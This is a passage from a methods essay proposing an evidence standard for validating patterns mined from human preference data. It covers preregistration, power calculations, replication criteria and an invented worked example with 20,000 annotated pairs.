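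## A standard for validating a mined pattern

Relabelling pairs or discounting a named bias changes a model's training based on a phrase an automated tool produced. The standard proposed here sets a separate test for each of the five claims a pattern may involve, because evidence for one often doesn't support the next. Most of its parts come from published work, some of it in other fields.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What counts as failure | What the developer may then write |
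| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. The pattern holds in this sample | A count that someone else can reproduce, with the number of pairs that differ on the feature | A rerun gives a different count | "In these pairs, responses with the feature won more often" |
| 2. It holds in the population sampled | A test on new annotators and new prompts, corrected for every pattern tested, and a run on shuffled labels | The interval rules out every effect large enough to matter, or shuffled labels often give equally strong results | "Responses with the feature win more often among annotators and prompts like these" |
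| 3. The description fits | A check of the name on random pairs, including inactive ones | The name misses over a fifth of the active pairs, or over a fifth of the pairs it picks out are inactive | The name itself, in place of a feature number |
| 4. The feature moved the annotators | New votes on edited pairs, with a control edit of similar size | The control edit changes the votes just as much | "Adding the feature makes people choose a response more often" |
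| 5. A model will learn it | Training runs with and without the pattern, several seeds each, and a run with as many random label changes | The difference is no larger than the spread between seeds | "Training on these labels makes this model do this more often" |

For the second claim, the two-stage test follows Ravuru and Srivastava, who require the same minimum effect in both halves of the data. The shuffled labels follow Kamitani and Shirakawa, and the description check extends the one Movva and colleagues run on active pairs. The edited pairs follow Bharadwaj and colleagues.

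The training test adds control runs to the relabelling experiment by Movva and colleagues. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) shows why these controls are useful. It retrained a reward model to reduce its bias, then compared the result with an unmodified model and with a crude alternative that used length alone. The crude version raised accuracy on the hard part of a benchmark from 42% to 72%, while the paper's method reached only 54%. But the crude version also cut accuracy on the easy part from 88% to 46%. A developer who measured only accuracy on the hard part would have wrongly chosen the crude version.

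The column on failure comes from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous AI capabilities. It requires a report to state what evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion. For full credit, the report must also state whether the evaluators registered their interpretation of the evidence in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. Registering with a third party suits companies that can't publish their data. The last column follows *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which asks authors to state whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic.

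### Does a plan fixed in advance reduce false findings?

Preregistration means recording the hypotheses and the planned analysis before seeing the results. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that venues for AI research don't require it. Evidence from other fields on whether it helps is mixed, and its value seems to depend largely on how detailed and binding the plan is.

The most binding form of preregistration is the registered report, where a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles and found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, found a similar gap in parapsychology, where 16% of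 results were significant in preregistered studies and 46.6% in the others. If psychic abilities don't exist, a single honest test per study would give about 5% significant results, so preregistration may have removed most but not all of the false positives.

Ordinary preregistration has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies and found that the preregistered studies did not have fewer positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors, although they more often included a power analysis. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in economics. Registration alone made no meaningful difference, but studies that also had a complete analysis plan showed significantly less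 p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result).

None of these comparisons assigned studies to preregistration at random, and researchers may register their riskier hypotheses. Many researchers also depart from their plans. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that only 15 of 92 published studies with a preregistration had fully followed it. Still, the results favour a complete plan over a vague one. For a mined pattern, the plan can be the code that will run on the confirmation half of the data.

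*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a light template for machine learning in which researchers fix the research question, variables, data, transformations, metrics and baselines before they touch the test set. The paper's own project included a program meant to enforce the plan, but nobody had connected it, and the paper found no evidence that it had ever run. A dated copy of the code held by someone outside the team would be harder to neglect.

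*Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* argues that the epistemic purpose of preregistration remains unclear, but here it has at least one clear purpose, which is to let a reader check how many tests the analyst ran. Dividing the significance threshold by 32 only works if the analyst ran 32 tests. Preregistration doesn't help with leaks or confounds, which exist whether or not anyone wrote a plan.

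A plan may also turn out to be bad. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tested whether a preference model rewards citations. Its registered control compared texts whose citation counts differed by at most one. The models' texts averaged 0.09 citations before post-training and 1.31 after it, so the most important comparison was between no citation and one, which the control still allowed. The paper then added an exact match on the number of citations, which brought a placebo comparison down to 50.35%, indistinguishable from chance. It reported both results, labelled the second as post hoc, and concluded only that the preference model rewards the number of citations, not their surface plausibility. This is a good way to depart from a plan because readers can see which analysis came first.

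### An invented example: 20,000 pairs

Suppose a developer has 20,000 preference pairs from 400 annotators. Each annotator wrote 50 prompts and judged one pair of responses for each prompt. The developer randomly assigns 200 annotators to the discovery half and 200 to the confirmation half. Because each annotator wrote their own prompts, this split also separates the prompts, apart from any duplicates.

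The developer trains an SAE with 32 features on the discovery half and has a language model name them. Then they fix the following:

- the SAE, the names and the regression, which controls for length
- 32 tests, one per feature, with standard errors that allow for similar votes from the same person
- the smallest win-rate change worth acting on, here 8 points
- the shuffling procedure, which reverses either all of an annotator's votes or none

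Only now does anyone look at the votes in the confirmation half.

### What the test is able to find

The plan also needs a power calculation, which gives the chance of detecting an effect of a given size. If the two responses differ on a feature in 10% of the 10,000 confirmation pairs, the test has 1,000 usable pairs. The standard error of the win rate is then √(0.25/1,000), or about 1.6 points. With a Bonferroni correction for 32 tests, an estimate must be at least 3.16 standard errors from 50%. For an 80% chance of passing, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that:

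(3.16 + 0.84) × 1.58 ≈ 6.3 points

The response with the feature must therefore win about 56% of the time. The win-rate change is about 13 points, twice the margin over 50%, because it compares that 56% with the 44% for responses that have less of the feature than their rivals.

The last column below adds the effect of individual taste, assuming it accounts for 5% of the variation in votes on the feature.

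| Share of pairs that differ | Usable pairs | Win rate needed | Win-rate change needed | Change needed, allowing for taste |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5,000 | 53% | 6 points | 8 points |
| 10% | 1,000 | 56% | 13 points | 14 points |
| 2% | 200 | 64% | 28 points | 29 points |

Annotators' taste matters most for common features, because each annotator votes on them many times. For rare features, the problem is the small number of pairs.

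Three of the 32 results might look like this. Each interval extends 3.16 standard errors on either side of its estimate, so the confidence level applies to all 32 intervals jointly.

| Feature | Share of pairs | Discovery estimate | Confirmation estimate | Interval | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks the user a question | 10% | −24 | −20 | −31 to −9 | Confirmed |
| Tells an anecdote | 10% | +13 | +6 | −5 to +17 | Undecided |
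| Uses headings | 50% | +5 | 0 | −7 to +7 | Too small to matter |

The developer reports only the confirmation estimates as effect sizes. Shuffling the labels 1,000 times gives at least one significant feature in 46 runs (4.6%), close to the intended 5%.

The confirmation half neither confirmed nor refuted the preference for anecdotes. Its interval includes zero, but it also includes effects twice the size the developer cares about. If the true change were exactly 8 points, this test would detect it only about 18% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take roughly three times as many annotators. The result for headings is negative, because the whole interval lies within 8 points of zero and the developer can conclude that any effect is too small to act on.

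### Checking the name

The developer draws 200 confirmation pairs where the question feature is active and 1,000 where it isn't. People who can't see the feature's values mark which response, if either, asks the user a question. They agree with the feature on 170 of the active pairs, or 85%, but they also mark a response in 50 of the inactive pairs.

Inactive pairs are nine times as common as active ones, so even a 5% error rate on them produces many wrong results. A search by name through all 10,000 pairs would return about 850 correct pairs and 450 wrong ones. The name fails because over a third of the results would be wrong.

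After reading the errors, the developer tests the name "ends with a question to the user" on a fresh sample. The new name correctly matches 168 of 200 active pairs and wrongly matches 20 of 1,000 inactive ones. About 18% of its matches would be wrong, so it narrowly passes. The fresh sample matters because the developer wrote the new name to fix the old one's errors.

### What counts as a replication

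The confirmation half comes from the same project as the discovery half, with the same instructions and models. Geneticists routinely deal with a similar limitation by retesting a link between a DNA variant and a disease in a second group of people, called a replication cohort. For preference data, the equivalent is a dataset with different annotators and responses from different models.

The results of replication studies depend heavily on how researchers define success. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) repeated 274 findings from 164 papers and assessed them with 13 definitions of success. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Under the strictest definition, a replication succeeded if its confidence interval contained the original effect, which ignores the uncertainty in the original estimate. The most lenient definition pooled the new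 data with the old, so the original positive result counted towards its own confirmation. When success meant a statistically significant result in the original direction, the rate was 49.3%.

Under the standard proposed here, a pattern replicates if the second dataset meets three conditions that the developer fixed beforehand:

1. Sign. The whole 95% interval lies on the same side of zero as the first confirmed estimate.
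2. Size. The new estimate is at least as large as the smallest effect worth acting on.
3. Agreement. The two estimates differ by no more than 1.96 × √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are their standard errors.

Suppose the second dataset gives −12 points for closing questions, with a standard error of 4 and an interval from −20 to −4. The first estimate was −20 with a standard error of 3.5. The two estimates differ by 8 points, which is within the 10.4 allowed under the third condition, so the pattern replicates, though it may be weaker in the second population.

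Judging replications by significance alone would misclassify some of them. In a very large dataset, an estimate of −1 point with an interval from −1.6 to −0.4 is significant and has the right sign, but it is far too small to count as a replication. An estimate of −11 with an interval from −23 to +1 in a small dataset isn't significant, but it fits the first result well, so that replication is undecided rather than failed.

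The first estimate must come from the confirmation half. In the social science study, the median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications. Some of that drop was inevitable because the researchers chose only positive results to repeat. A developer who used the discovery estimate of a hand-picked pattern as the target would set the target too high for the same reason.

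A clear failure in the second dataset limits what the developer can say about other populations, but it doesn't invalidate the first result. With more than two datasets, the partial conjunction tests that Dey and colleagues compare can support a claim such as "the pattern holds in at least three of five datasets". They note that there is no clear rule for how many datasets are enough, and they test each number in turn. The developer can report the highest number that passes instead of choosing a threshold.

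### Testing the change before making it

So far the developer can write that responses ending with a question lost more often, by 20 points in one dataset and 12 in another. Suppose they now want a model that asks for clarification when a request is unclear, and plan to reverse the labels on 500 pairs in which such a question lost. They train four versions of the model, with three seeds each:

- the original labels
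- the 500 planned reversals
- 500 random reversals
- 500 reversals chosen by a plain search for responses that end in a question mark

The outcome, which the plan specifies in advance, is how often the model ends its answer with a question when given 500 unclear requests and 500 clear ones, none of them used in training.

Suppose the rates on unclear requests are 5%, 14%, 5% and 13%, and runs with different seeds differ by about 2 percentage points. The labels evidently affect the behaviour, which supports claim 5. The plain search worked about as well as the SAE feature and anyone can inspect it, so the developer may as well use the search. But if questions became just as common on clear requests, the model would have learned to ask more often whether or not it helps.

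### What to report

A short list would let readers judge most published patterns:

1. the number of patterns tried, including discarded ones, and how many SAE sizes, prompts and seeds the team tried
2. the rule that selected the patterns shown
3. the numbers of annotators, prompts and pairs that differ on each feature, and how the team split them
4. the confirmation estimate and interval for every pattern tested
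5. how often each name misses active pairs and matches inactive ones
6. the results with shuffled labels
7. every departure from the plan
8. which of the five claims the evidence supports

The first two items come from Kamitani and Shirakawa, who ask researchers to disclose how many analyses they tried and how they selected among them. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) likewise recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations researchers tested, and that authors present unregistered work as exploratory. The fourth item matters because researchers who have a plan can still leave failures out of a paper.

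### Cost, and the loss of useful leads

Most of the statistical checks take little compute. *The Dead Salmons* notes that several of its controls need no more than a single pass through the model. Collecting human judgements takes more effort. The description check above used 2,400, and an editing experiment needs about 400 for each kind of edit to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the real edit and the control. Twelve training runs may be feasible for a small model but not for a very large one, in which case the developer can run the test on a smaller model and say so. *Reproducibility* adds that preregistration can cause stress and lengthen projects, although researchers who have used it recommend it overall.

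A more serious objection is that strict rules would keep promising patterns from being reported. Neufeld and colleagues quote the statistician John Tukey, who defended exploration by asking, "How can an undetected criminal be put on trial?" He was right that someone has to find a pattern before anyone can test it, and these tools are useful mainly because they find things nobody thought to look for. A rule against publishing any unconfirmed pattern would waste much of that usefulness.

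The standard therefore matches the evidence to the use.

| Use | Claims that need support |
| --- | --- |
| Deciding what to read or test next | 1 |
| Removing individual pairs that someone has read and judged wrong | 1 |
| Publishing what tends to win in a population | 2 and 3 |
| Saying what annotators like or dislike | 2, 3 and 4 |
| Relabelling in bulk, or penalising a feature in training | 2, 3 and 5, plus 4 if the right repair depends on why people voted as they did |

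An unreliable list can still be good enough for the first use. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, five automated methods reported between 6.6 and 8.1 behaviours on average, of which between 2.0 and 3.7 passed verification. Reading examples of eight candidates is worthwhile if three turn out to be real problems, but changing the training data for all eight would probably be a mistake in several cases.

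The second use covers rare and dangerous patterns, where the objection is strongest. If 40 pairs in a dataset reward instructions for making a weapon, no test on 20,000 pairs is likely to confirm a general preference for them. The developer can read those 40 pairs and remove them without that confirmation, because the decision depends on what the pairs contain and not on how other annotators would vote.

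Small datasets also need an exception. If the search never used the votes, ordinary tests are valid on all the pairs, so a developer with 2,000 pairs may skip the split and keep the rest of the standard. If the search did use the votes, as Inverse Constitutional AI does, 2,000 pairs may be too few to confirm anything but a strong and common preference. The developer should then treat the results as unconfirmed and collect more votes before changing any labels.
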